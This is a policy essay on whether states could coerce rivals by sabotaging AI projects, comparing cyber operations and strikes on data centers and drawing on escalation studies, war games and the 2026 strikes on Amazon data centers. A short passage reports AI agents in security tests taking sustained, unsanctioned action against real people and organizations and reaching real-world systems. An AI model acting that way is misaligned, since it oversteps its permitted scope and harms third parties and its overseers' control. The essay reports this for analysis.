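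Fearon's argument does not rule out every kind of sabotage. Suppose the project is worth only 10 to the developer and the threatener would lose only 10 if it succeeded, while both sides' losses from war are unchanged. By the formulas above, a threatener whose sabotage works half the time would accept a risk of war of about 5 percent, but the developer would stop only if the risk reached about 7 percent, so the threat fails. If the sabotage works nine times out of ten, the threatener would accept a risk of up to 9 percent and the developer would stop at little more than 1 percent, so the threat can work. When a project is worth this little, states have a reason to avoid missile strikes, but perhaps not to avoid reliable sabotage that is unlikely to start a war.

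He also warns against assuming that AI will have unlimited powers. If we assume it could do anything the laws of physics allow, including brainwashing foreign generals, then the only rational policy is to destroy all such work immediately, everywhere. This is a fair objection to the more extreme versions of the case for MAIM. But a government that doesn't believe in mind control might still be frightened by a moderate chance that its submarines will become easy to find.

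In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's argument but, like Mueller, think that unjustified fears matter too, because they could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is ahead, because AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and existing tests of its abilities are unreliable. Two states could then enter a confrontation with each believing it had the better chance of winning. Fearon himself thinks a nuclear attack is more likely to result from mutual fear in an intense crisis than from a calculated decision to disarm a rival. Sabotaging a valuable AI project could start such a crisis, even if the AI would never have threatened anyone's missiles.

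## Whether cyber operations can carry a risk that coerces

A state that decided to sabotage a rival's AI project would probably try a cyber operation first. It might set the project back without killing anyone, and the developer might never learn who was responsible. These advantages also make cyber operations poor threats. Schelling's mechanism requires a real risk of disaster that both sides recognize and share. The threatener must be able to adjust the risk, and the risk must end when the developer complies. All of these conditions are hard to meet with cyber sabotage.

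### What a hidden attack cannot show

Some cyberattacks leave few visible signs and cause little diplomatic trouble, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage. But because training runs are unpredictable, a developer may blame a disappointing model on bad luck and so have no reason to fear a war.

Secrecy also reduces the risk itself. Suppose the developer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the sabotage, a 60 percent chance of then blaming the right state, and a 10 percent chance of then retaliating in a way that leads to war. The risk of war is the product of these figures, or 3 percent. If the threatener hides its work better, the first two figures fall, and the risk of war falls with them.

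Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A government could announce that it was ready while keeping each operation secret. The developer would then know that some danger existed, but not whether it was growing or whether stopping the project had ended it.

A rival developer won't fear a cyber capability it doesn't know about, but demonstrating the capability can make it less useful, which isn't true of testing a missile. A cyber capability usually depends on a flaw in the target's systems, and an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks points out that a demonstration can prompt the target to fix the flaw or adapt.

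Governments have found partial ways around this. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) recounts that in June 2019 the United States revealed it had planted malware in Russia's electrical grid to deter Russia from interfering with American interests. A government can give such a warning without saying exactly where the malware is. An AI developer that received one might have to interrupt its work to search for the malware, which would delay it somewhat even if it never gave in. But the threat would end once the developer found and closed the security hole.

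Access can also disappear without warning, for instance when someone updates the software. A threatener with access is therefore tempted to use it while it lasts. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call a version of this the cyber commitment problem. A state with a temporary cyber advantage over an enemy's forces has a reason to exploit it quickly, including by other military means. But deterrence requires the state to leave the weapon unused for as long as the rival complies.

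If the developer stops, it will struggle to confirm that the intruder has left. It may therefore expect the danger to continue whether or not it stops, which weakens its reason to comply.

### How rarely cyber operations escalate

Cyber operations have seldom led to escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, report that studies of real cases, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or during conflicts. Scholars usually explain this by saying that most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse.

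For the Atlantic Council study, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two imaginary nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber responses. Only 5.5 percent of Israelis, 9.9 percent of Americans and 15.8 percent of Russians chose to escalate. Starting the crisis with a cyber incident made little difference to these percentages. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an earlier survey of 800 people, in which 18 percent preferred escalatory offensive options and 52 percent chose to de-escalate.

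In a 2019 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider told Americans about attacks that had similar effects but varied whether the attacker had used cyber or conventional means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after the cyberattack. They seem to treat cyberattacks as a separate and less serious kind of hostility, even when the damage is similar. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, but a survey can isolate the effect of the weapon, which is rarely possible in a real crisis.

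Schneider studied war games in which American officials faced comparable choices between 2011 and 2016. According to the Atlantic Council study, the players used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes, and worried that using them would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. This caution suggests that officials may have feared cyberattacks more than the public did.

A larger series of games produced a different attitude. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong rival. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the rival's nuclear command system with a cyberattack. Some learned that the rival could do this to them, some learned both, and the rest learned neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of two scenarios. In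 the severe one, where the rival had invaded, 9 percent of teams did.

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber capability. Among teams that had it and were not vulnerable in return, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, and 82 percent used the cyber capability in the severe scenario. Many players thought a cyberattack was less escalatory than other options because it was less visible, even though its target was the system that controls nuclear weapons. The danger in this game came mainly from the attackers' confidence. The teams did not play against a live opponent, so the game shows what attackers would try but provides little evidence of how a victim would respond to an actual attack.

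Case studies support the same conclusion as the surveys. Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argue that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down. An attack may also end the access that governments use to gather intelligence, which discourages them from going further. They do find that a cyber operation could cause inadvertent escalation under narrow conditions, mostly involving nuclear command systems.

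### Easy to threaten and easy to ignore

A low risk of war makes a threat of sabotage more credible, because the threatener can carry it out without much danger to itself. But the developer then has little to fear beyond the damage to its project.

These two effects differ widely in the starting case used earlier, where the developer would gain 30 from the project and lose 70 in a war. Suppose a cyberattack carries a 1 percent risk of war. The threatener would gain by attacking even if the attack had only a 2 percent chance of ruining the project, but the developer would stop only if it expected the attack to have about a 98 percent chance of success. At a 5 percent risk of war, that chance would still have to be about 88 percent for the developer to stop.

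Repetition could raise the total risk. Twenty attacks that each carried a 1 percent risk would carry a combined risk of about 18 percent, just enough to stop the developer if the whole campaign had an even chance of ruining the project. If each attack carried a risk of only 0.1 percent, the campaign would need almost 200 attacks. For the threat to work, the developer would also have to see the attacks as one campaign and expect it to continue. States already put up with frequent intrusions by their rivals, so the developer may learn from each new one that it can live with them.

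Choosing a cyberattack can also make the threatener look cautious. In Jensen and Valeriano's survey, 110 Americans recommended a show of military force when they had no cyber options, but only 66 did when they had them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* describes cyber operations as "accommodative signaling", which lets a government act while showing that it wants to avoid escalation. Such a signal is useful for ending a crisis, but a developer that understands it will conclude that the threatener is afraid to go further.

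Jensen and Valeriano call cyber options "weak instruments of coercion". In another study, which The Washington Post quoted, they wrote, "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". If cyberattacks do not beget attacks, they carry little of the risk of escalation on which Schelling's mechanism depends.

### How the danger could be greater

All this evidence comes from imaginary crises or from operations that governments considered safe enough to carry out. An attempt to wreck a project that its owner thinks will decide the balance of power would be much more serious than most of those operations, and it might happen when the two states were already close to fighting.

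Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the circumstances. In relatively peaceful periods, cyber operations can ease tensions because they give leaders nonlethal options that look less threatening than conventional weapons. In an acute crisis, they create more opportunities for provocation and can push the two sides toward war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* likewise warns that operations meant to calm a crisis could make it worse, and notes that nobody has direct experience to go on. Findings from ordinary rivalry may therefore not apply to a confrontation over superintelligence.

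A cyberattack may also spread beyond its target. The usual example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found it on computers outside the plant, and by the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The worm's designers had made it do damage only where it found the particular equipment used at Natanz, so nearly all the other machines were unharmed. The spread exposed the operation but did not start a war.

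Stuxnet did real but temporary damage at Natanz. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, says that it destroyed a fifth of Iran's centrifuges and that Iran did not retaliate on a comparable scale. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration estimated Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts thought the delay was shorter, because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Delaying a rival AI project that long might matter a great deal if the threatener used the time to catch up. But Stuxnet worked purely by denial. Nobody told Iran what it had to do to make the attacks stop, and for a long time Iran didn't know it was being attacked.

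Other malware has spread well beyond its intended target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it disabled computers at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Western governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges, not force. Attackers can therefore lose control of malware, but in the best-known cases the result was financial loss and embarrassment.

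An attack on a data center could also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI project. Large data centers often draw power from the same grid as homes and hospitals, and a company that trains AI may run services for the armed forces on the same networks. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that public support for retaliatory airstrikes was much higher after cyberattacks that killed Americans than after ones that caused only economic damage. A threatener who meant only to disrupt a training run could cause a power failure that kills people, and the developer's government would then be under pressure to respond.

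The developer may also misread an intrusion, because access for spying can look the same as access for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham describe how a state might mistake intelligence gathering for preparation to attack and strike first, particularly if it found the intruder in its nuclear command networks during a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* calls the usual fears about cyber operations causing nuclear escalation overstated, but warns against using such ambiguous operations to send signals in a nuclear crisis. If a military command system depended on the same networks as an AI project, an intruder looking for the project might cause the same alarm.

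Efforts to guard against an intruder can add to the danger. In the milder scenario of the 2023 war game, most players on teams that were only vulnerable said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. But some vulnerable teams let lower-level commanders decide to launch, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. This would make an accidental war more likely, and neither side's leaders would fully control the risk.

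Such possibilities make the risk more realistic, but they don't give the threatener much control over it. The rival developer may ignore them if they are rare. If one does occur, the threatener may be as surprised as the rival and unable to limit what follows.

### When nobody is sure who attacked

A developer that notices sabotage still has to decide whom to blame. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modeled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, several potential attackers each decide whether to attack a defender, who has only imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who carried it out. The defender wants to retaliate against the guilty party and nobody else.

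In this model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose an attack came from one of two states, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. If both were equally likely to attack, each has a 50 percent chance of being guilty. If one becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, the less aggressive state's chance of being guilty falls to 25 percent. A defender that retaliates only against a state it thinks is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty will no longer retaliate against the less aggressive state, so that state has less reason to hold back. A leading AI project might face several foreign rivals, as well as criminals and hostile insiders, so each would share suspicion with the others.

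Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence in the model, but it can weaken it. Suppose the defender retaliates when it is at least 70 percent sure who attacked, and after its first report it is 80 percent sure that a particular state is guilty. It would retaliate every time. If it investigates further, it might become certain half the time and drop to 60 percent the other half. The average is still 80 percent, but a guilty state now escapes retaliation more than a third of the time. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can also weaken deterrence.

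The model concerns a defender trying to deter attacks, and here the defender is the developer. Poor attribution reduces the attacker's danger of retaliation, and some of the danger that remains falls on states that did nothing. If the developer wrongly blames another state, the attacker does not share the risk of a war between them.

The threatener could claim responsibility for the attack. A claim without evidence proves little, because another state could make it too, and convincing evidence may reveal how the attacker got in. But a state that gives up its anonymity shows the developer that it is willing to risk retaliation.

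Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky also find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, though not necessarily one of retaliating more after every kind of evidence. A developer that did this would make sabotage more dangerous for both the threatener and itself. If the threatener attacked anyway, the developer's commitment would have created some of the shared risk that cyber operations normally lack.

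### What AI-run hacking changes

AI systems can now carry out some cyberattacks from start to finish. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by a British government research body on December 1, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. In April the institute had reported that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the newer model a head start.

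A frontier AI developer would be a harder target because it has security staff and powerful models of its own. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, but none in the most difficult category. Reliable sabotage of a well-protected project may therefore still be difficult, but AI models' hacking abilities are improving quickly.

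AI could ease the secrecy dilemma or make it worse. A state that can easily find new weaknesses loses less by revealing one, because it can expect to find another. It could demonstrate its access, let the developer close the hole, and then demonstrate access again, which would be much more like a missile test. But defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux operating system's developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. A threatener may therefore sooner lose access that it had hoped to keep in reserve. The advantage probably goes to whichever side has better models and applies them faster, and the leading developer is likely to do well at both.

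The number of possible culprits is also growing. The AI Security Institute found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that cheap models of this kind have helped attackers work faster and at larger scale since September. Skill is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a particular government carried out an attack. Under the attribution model, this makes covert sabotage safer for the attacker and less useful for brinkmanship.

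*Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives some idea of how a state might use AI in a crisis. Members of two congressional committees played the American government in a dispute over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then shifted to targets the American side had left exposed. CSIS calls this cyber coercion, but China mainly gained time, which is closer to denial. Such attacks could also create danger, because American leaders would have to decide whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one.

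AI agents may supply the element of chance more directly, by doing things that nobody ordered. In a routine test, the AI Security Institute ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer.

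A government that released such agents into a rival's networks would create a risk it didn't fully control. It might intend to disrupt one training run, but the agents might go on to attack a power company or a military supplier. This resembles Schelling's climber more closely than other cyber operations do. The developer could believe in this danger even if it was sure that the government's leaders were cautious.

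But the threatener would have trouble controlling the risk. It couldn't set the risk at a chosen level, such as 5 or 20 percent, and it might not be able to recall every agent once the developer complied. The agents could do their damage in hours, before the developer's leaders had understood the demand. Those leaders might also think the threatener had ordered something an agent did by mistake, which is the kind of misreading Jervis described.

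### Which kinds of cyber sabotage could serve brinkmanship

The table compares four kinds of cyber sabotage. Its ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured these risks for attacks on AI projects.

| Kind of sabotage | Risk of war | Can the developer see the risk? | Can the threatener limit and end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden damage to a project | Very low | Usually not | Mostly |
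| Open attack on a project, with responsibility admitted | Low, but higher in a crisis | Yes | Partly |
| Attack on power or networks that others share | Higher, especially if people die | Yes | Poorly |
| AI agents with wide freedom to act | Unknown | Perhaps only afterward | Poorly |

Hidden damage can help deny a rival its goal, but it is almost useless for brinkmanship. Attacks on shared systems carry more danger, but they would risk the lives of people outside the project and might unite the developer's public behind it. Loosely controlled AI agents create uncertainty that the threatener cannot dependably end.

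The remaining option is cyberattacks that the threatener admits to. They show the developer that the threatener will act, and both governments then have to worry about how the developer will respond. The threatener can pause between attacks and repeat its demand. Each attack probably carries too little risk to stop a determined developer, but it can make the threat of a later, more violent step more credible, especially if the threatener is visibly preparing one. Most of the pressure would then come from that threat.

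Open cyberattacks would have to be very reliable to coerce at a low risk of war. Sabotage that works nine times out of ten needs to carry a 4 percent risk of war to coerce, which seems possible in a tense crisis. But an open attack warns the developer, making a second attack harder. The threatener would have to keep its success rate high against a rival that was repairing its systems after every attack.

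## Whether strikes on data centers carry enough escalation risk to coerce

Unlike a hidden cyberattack, a strike on a data center, or on the power plants and chip factories that serve it, would clearly raise the danger of war. The developer would notice it immediately and would usually know who was responsible, and people might die. But the threatener would share the danger of war and would have to accept it before ordering the strike.

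### How many sites, and with what weapons

Mazarr thinks threats of this kind are not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the threatener faces the same problem Schelling started with, which is that nobody believes a threat of deliberate nuclear attack.

Other writers think a few targets would be enough. Delaney notes that AI computing is still very centralized and relatively easy to destroy, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers can easily put the largest sites underground. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, describes training clusters of more than 100,000 specialized chips and training runs that could need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Few places can supply that much electricity, and a developer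 could hardly hide such a large site from satellites.

Which side is right depends partly on what the threatener wants to stop. Training a much larger model probably requires one or a few enormous sites. But fully automated AI research would consist largely of running many copies of existing models, and a developer could spread much of that work over ordinary data centers. A threatener that waits until the research is automated may therefore face a target list closer to Mazarr's. Destroying computers also does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. Delaney adds that the developer might keep going by moving into hardened underground sites or splitting its training among several locations.

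The United States could attack with long-range bombers, or with cruise missiles from ships and submarines. Many of China's large data centers are far inland, so bombers would have to cross defended airspace to reach them, and a crew might be shot down and captured. A raid on two or three sites might get through, but hitting hundreds would probably require suppressing China's air defenses first, and Chinese commanders would find that hard to distinguish from the start of a general war.

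China has fewer options for striking the American mainland. Its bombers could not easily get there, and its ships and submarines would have to cross the Pacific to bring most targets within range of their cruise missiles. Its intercontinental missiles could reach any American data center in about half an hour, but they are designed to carry nuclear warheads.

### The half hour before impact

American satellites would detect the launch of a long-range Chinese missile within minutes, but they could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear, a problem strategists call warhead ambiguity. Delaney points out that China does not seem to have a way to strike with its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, that the United States would know was non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use them.

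If China fired a missile at an American data center, the president would have to decide how to respond before it landed. He would have good reason to wait, because one missile could not disarm the United States and American submarines would survive whatever happened. But the attack would look more like a nuclear one if China needed to hit more targets. Twenty missiles heading for sites in a dozen states would be more alarming than one, particularly if some of the sites were near military bases or command centers.

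In 2006 the Bush administration sought a similar weapon, asking Congress for money to put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles, which normally carry nuclear ones. Congress refused, largely because Russia might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack.

A warning can reduce the ambiguity about whether a missile is carrying a nuclear warhead. In November 2024 Russia fired its new nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a non-nuclear payload. It notified the United States shortly beforehand through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risks. But the United States was not the target, and a government that saw missiles coming toward its own territory would have to take the attacker's word for what they carried.

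American bombers create a milder version of the problem. Some types can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, but they take hours to arrive and their commanders can recall them.

Warhead ambiguity partly fits Schelling's theory, because a threatener determined to avoid nuclear war may still be unable to prevent the developer from misreading its missiles. But once the missiles are in the air, the threatener cannot adjust the danger and the developer cannot end it by giving in. This particular danger ends when the missiles land and everyone knows what they carried. Such a one-time risk might frighten a developer in advance, but it would not produce the mounting pressure that Schelling's armored column was supposed to produce in Berlin.

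### From the impact to a wider war

The threatener would also lose control in several ways after the attack. It can choose which building to strike, but it can't determine exactly who dies. A data center employs few people for its size, but a missile can miss, and a fire can spread. Kreps and Das's surveys suggest that deaths would make it harder for the developer's government to do nothing.

The damage may also spread through the electrical grid, as it could after a cyberattack. Even a strike on the data center alone would suddenly remove a very large load from the grid, and the threatener could not be sure how well the grid would withstand the loss.

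Some of the damage may be military, whether or not the threatener intended it. David Deptula, a retired American air force general, has argued that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's long-range munitions, combat aircraft, space systems, missile defenses and drones (Fortune, 2026). A data center that trains AI may also do some of this work, or share a site and a power line with one that does. If the developer's officers lost part of their network during the attack, they might suspect that it was meant to blind them before a larger one. It could take them hours to find out what they had lost, and they might feel they had to act sooner.

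The developer's leaders could then retaliate against the threatener's own data centers, but, as Mueller observed, a state that is behind in AI might not mind that very much. They would probably be more tempted to attack the bases, ships or aircraft used in the strike, some of which may be on an ally's territory. If American bombers had flown from a base in Japan, China might attack the base, and Japan would be at war over a decision it might not have helped make. If China had struck the American mainland, the United States could ask its NATO allies to treat that as an attack on all of them. Neither of the original two governments could fully control what these other governments decided.

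By this stage the threatener would have lost soldiers or sailors, and the dispute would no longer be only about an AI project. For the threat to work, the developer must be able to end the danger by shutting the project down, and it could not rely on that once the dispute had widened. The developer can be sure of escaping the danger only by giving in before the strike.

The total risk of nuclear war would be hard to estimate because errors at each step compound. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the developer answers a strike with force, a 60 percent chance that the threatener then responds, a 50 percent chance that the fighting spreads to allies or to the two sides' main forces, and a 30 percent chance that this leads to nuclear war. The combined risk is about 7 percent. If each estimate is ten points too low, the true risk is about 15 percent. Officials would struggle to estimate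 the chances of unprecedented events to within ten points, as the spread of American estimates in 1962 suggests.

### Too dangerous to order or too safe to fear

The threatener would therefore have trouble finding a strike of the right size, because a larger strike is more likely both to ruin the project and to start a war. The threatener may not dare to order a strike dangerous enough to frighten the developer, and the developer may decide to put up with one that is safe enough to order.

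The table applies the earlier formulas to three hypothetical strikes, using the gains and losses from the starting case. The chances of success and war are invented.

| Target of the strike | Chance that it ruins the project | Risk of war | Least risk that stops the developer | Most risk the threatener accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three sites | 60% | 5% | 15% | 29% | The developer carries on |
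| The largest sites and their power supply | 75% | 20% | 10% | 33% | The threat can work |
| Hundreds of sites | 90% | 60% | 4% | 38% | The threatener holds back |

Only the threat of the middle strike is both credible and frightening enough to stop the developer. The threat of the smallest strike is credible because the threatener would gain by carrying it out, but the strike carries too little risk to stop the developer. The largest strike would be frightening enough, but the threat isn't credible because the developer knows that the threatener would be worse off for ordering it.

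There may be no strike that is risky enough to make the developer stop but safe enough for the threatener to order. If the developer spread its computers out until the second strike had only a 40 percent chance of ruining the project, the developer would stop only at a risk of at least 20.5 percent, while the threatener would accept at most about 21 percent. No government could aim for a range that narrow. The disagreement over the number of targets therefore bears on whether the threat can coerce, as well as on whether the strike is militarily feasible. The threatener has a fairly wide range of risk to work with if only a few sites are essential, but if it had to destroy hundreds, any strike it would dare to order would probably fail to stop the project. The threatener could try to make a large strike safer to order, but the developer would see the precautions and fear the strike less.

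The threatener could begin with a small strike and suggest that worse would follow. For example, it might give people time to leave one site, destroy it, and then repeat its demand. The strike would be relatively safe to order and would make the threat of another more credible. It would also give the developer reason to disperse its remaining computers, move its air defenses and prepare a response. Unlike a blockade, which keeps up pressure while both sides wait, a strike is over in minutes, and the developer then decides whether to raise the danger.

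### When a government might strike anyway

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when leaders would be tempted to launch a preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an attack to stop a rival state from becoming stronger later. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

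Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version RAND published. Leaders will consider how the balance of power is about to shift, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes the possibility that the rival, once stronger, would make excessive demands without fighting.

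The first three correspond roughly to quantities in the formulas above: the threatener's loss if the project succeeds, the chance that a strike ruins it, and the risk of war and how bad the war would be. The fourth is not in those formulas. Suppose the threatener in the starting case believes a successful project has an even chance of leading to a war as bad as the one it risks by striking. Its expected loss from doing nothing then rises from 40 to 70. For a strike with an even chance of ruining the project, the most risk of war it will accept rises from 25 to about 54 percent. A government that thinks war is coming sooner or later may therefore order a strike that it would otherwise consider far too dangerous.

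Burdette and Demelash found that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think that whoever gets there first will keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Mazarr adds that a developer that reached superintelligence before anyone struck it might be able to block an attack. A government that believed this would want to strike early, when it had the least evidence that a strike was necessary.

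A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some support to the point about first-mover advantages. Participants advised the American government during an imagined crisis on the path to AGI, and those who thought being first was an advantage favored more aggressive responses. They were not deciding whether to risk their own cities, so their answers may show the direction of this belief's effect more reliably than its size.

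Even so, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, keeps both findings.

The second finding doesn't fit MAIM well, because in the usual account the state that is behind attacks the leader. The reason may be that a state that already has AGI can see what it is worth and may think its new capabilities would limit the damage from retaliation, while a state that fears a rival's unfinished project has to guess at both. If so, the states that most need a threat of strikes would have the most trouble making one credible, and some of the most believable threats would come from a state that already has AGI and is trying to keep its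 rivals behind.

Burdette and Demelash wrote that leaders might use force if they believed that AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without a general war. The second belief complicates brinkmanship. A developer that shares it has little to fear beyond losing the project, while one that expects escalation may be frightened into stopping but also has reason to doubt that the threatener would carry out the threat.

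Hendrycks and Khoja say the calculation could be different for Russia, which has a weak AI program of its own. They think such a country might prefer outright preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. Russia also has a large nuclear arsenal, so its threat would combine unusually strong motives with a risk nobody could dismiss. But if Fearon is right, that arsenal would continue to protect Russia, giving its leaders less reason to go to war.

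### What Stokes recommended

American policy analysts now discuss such strikes publicly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He makes nine recommendations, including that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends creating diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He does not recommend attacking data centers.

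Stokes treats strikes as an option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that conventional munitions could destroy data centers, and that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as saying that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

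Some coverage presented this as a call for war. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presents the bombing in its headline as Stokes's own advice. The Chinese news portal China.com ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a headline that says an American think tank has proposed military strikes on Chinese data centers and calls the idea extremely reckless. The American arms analyst William Hartung had also objected that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might use them in the future. His objection applies to a strike but has less force against an exercise, which might persuade officials that they would never want to order a strike.

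The episode shows how a rival can learn of a danger without any government having made a threat. Chinese readers learned that Americans were discussing strikes on Chinese data centers, but nobody made a demand or promised that meeting it would end the danger. Such reports, if they affect China's developers at all, probably prompt them to disperse and protect their computers. A strike would then be less likely to succeed, which would make any later threat less credible.

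Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for striking. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes be unable to. A government that agreed would expect to lose less if a rival built AGI first, so it would accept less risk of war to prevent that.

### Data centers in the Iran war

Attacks on data centers have already happened, though not over an AI project. On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, and Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the March 1 attacks on Amazon's data centers as part of that response. Drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian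 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud-computing companies, and it knocked out two of the three groups of data centers that make up Amazon's UAE region.

Kahn (2026) reported that the Amazon outages affected banking and payments, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds ride sharing, food delivery and business software. The same article notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model on Amazon's cloud, though the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Iran's Revolutionary Guard reportedly said it attacked the Bahrain site because the American military used it. The Intercept (2026) asked whether companies that work closely with armed forces have become fair targets, a question that would also apply to an AI developer with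 defense contracts.

The Washington Times (2026), citing analysts, reported that both the United States and Iran had attacked data centers. One site hit early in the war handled banking transactions and was said to be the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guard. The Guard reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data center in the UAE if American forces bombed Iran's electrical grid.

The threat against Stargate is the most relevant of these events to coercion, but Iran made it to protect its grid and did not demand that anyone stop developing AI. Iran picked an AI data center because the site was valuable and within reach, so this was a threat of punishment.

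The clearest response to the attacks on Amazon was commercial. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* quotes Amazon advising customers who use its Middle Eastern data centers to move their work to other regions. This is some evidence that computing can survive the loss of a few sites, at least when it consists of ordinary business software. Moving a training run that needs 100,000 chips in one place would be much harder.

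The war provides almost no evidence about whether such a strike causes escalation. The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can tell which of its later attacks, if any, were a response to the damaged data centers. Iran had little left to lose by provoking a country that had just killed its leader. It also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the case that matters here is between two nuclear-armed states.

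The location makes it an even weaker test. The damaged buildings belonged to an American company but were in the UAE and Bahrain. Those governments had to decide whether to respond to an attack on their own territory, and neither has nuclear weapons. The American government could treat the damage as a company's loss, which would have been much harder if the drones had hit Virginia.

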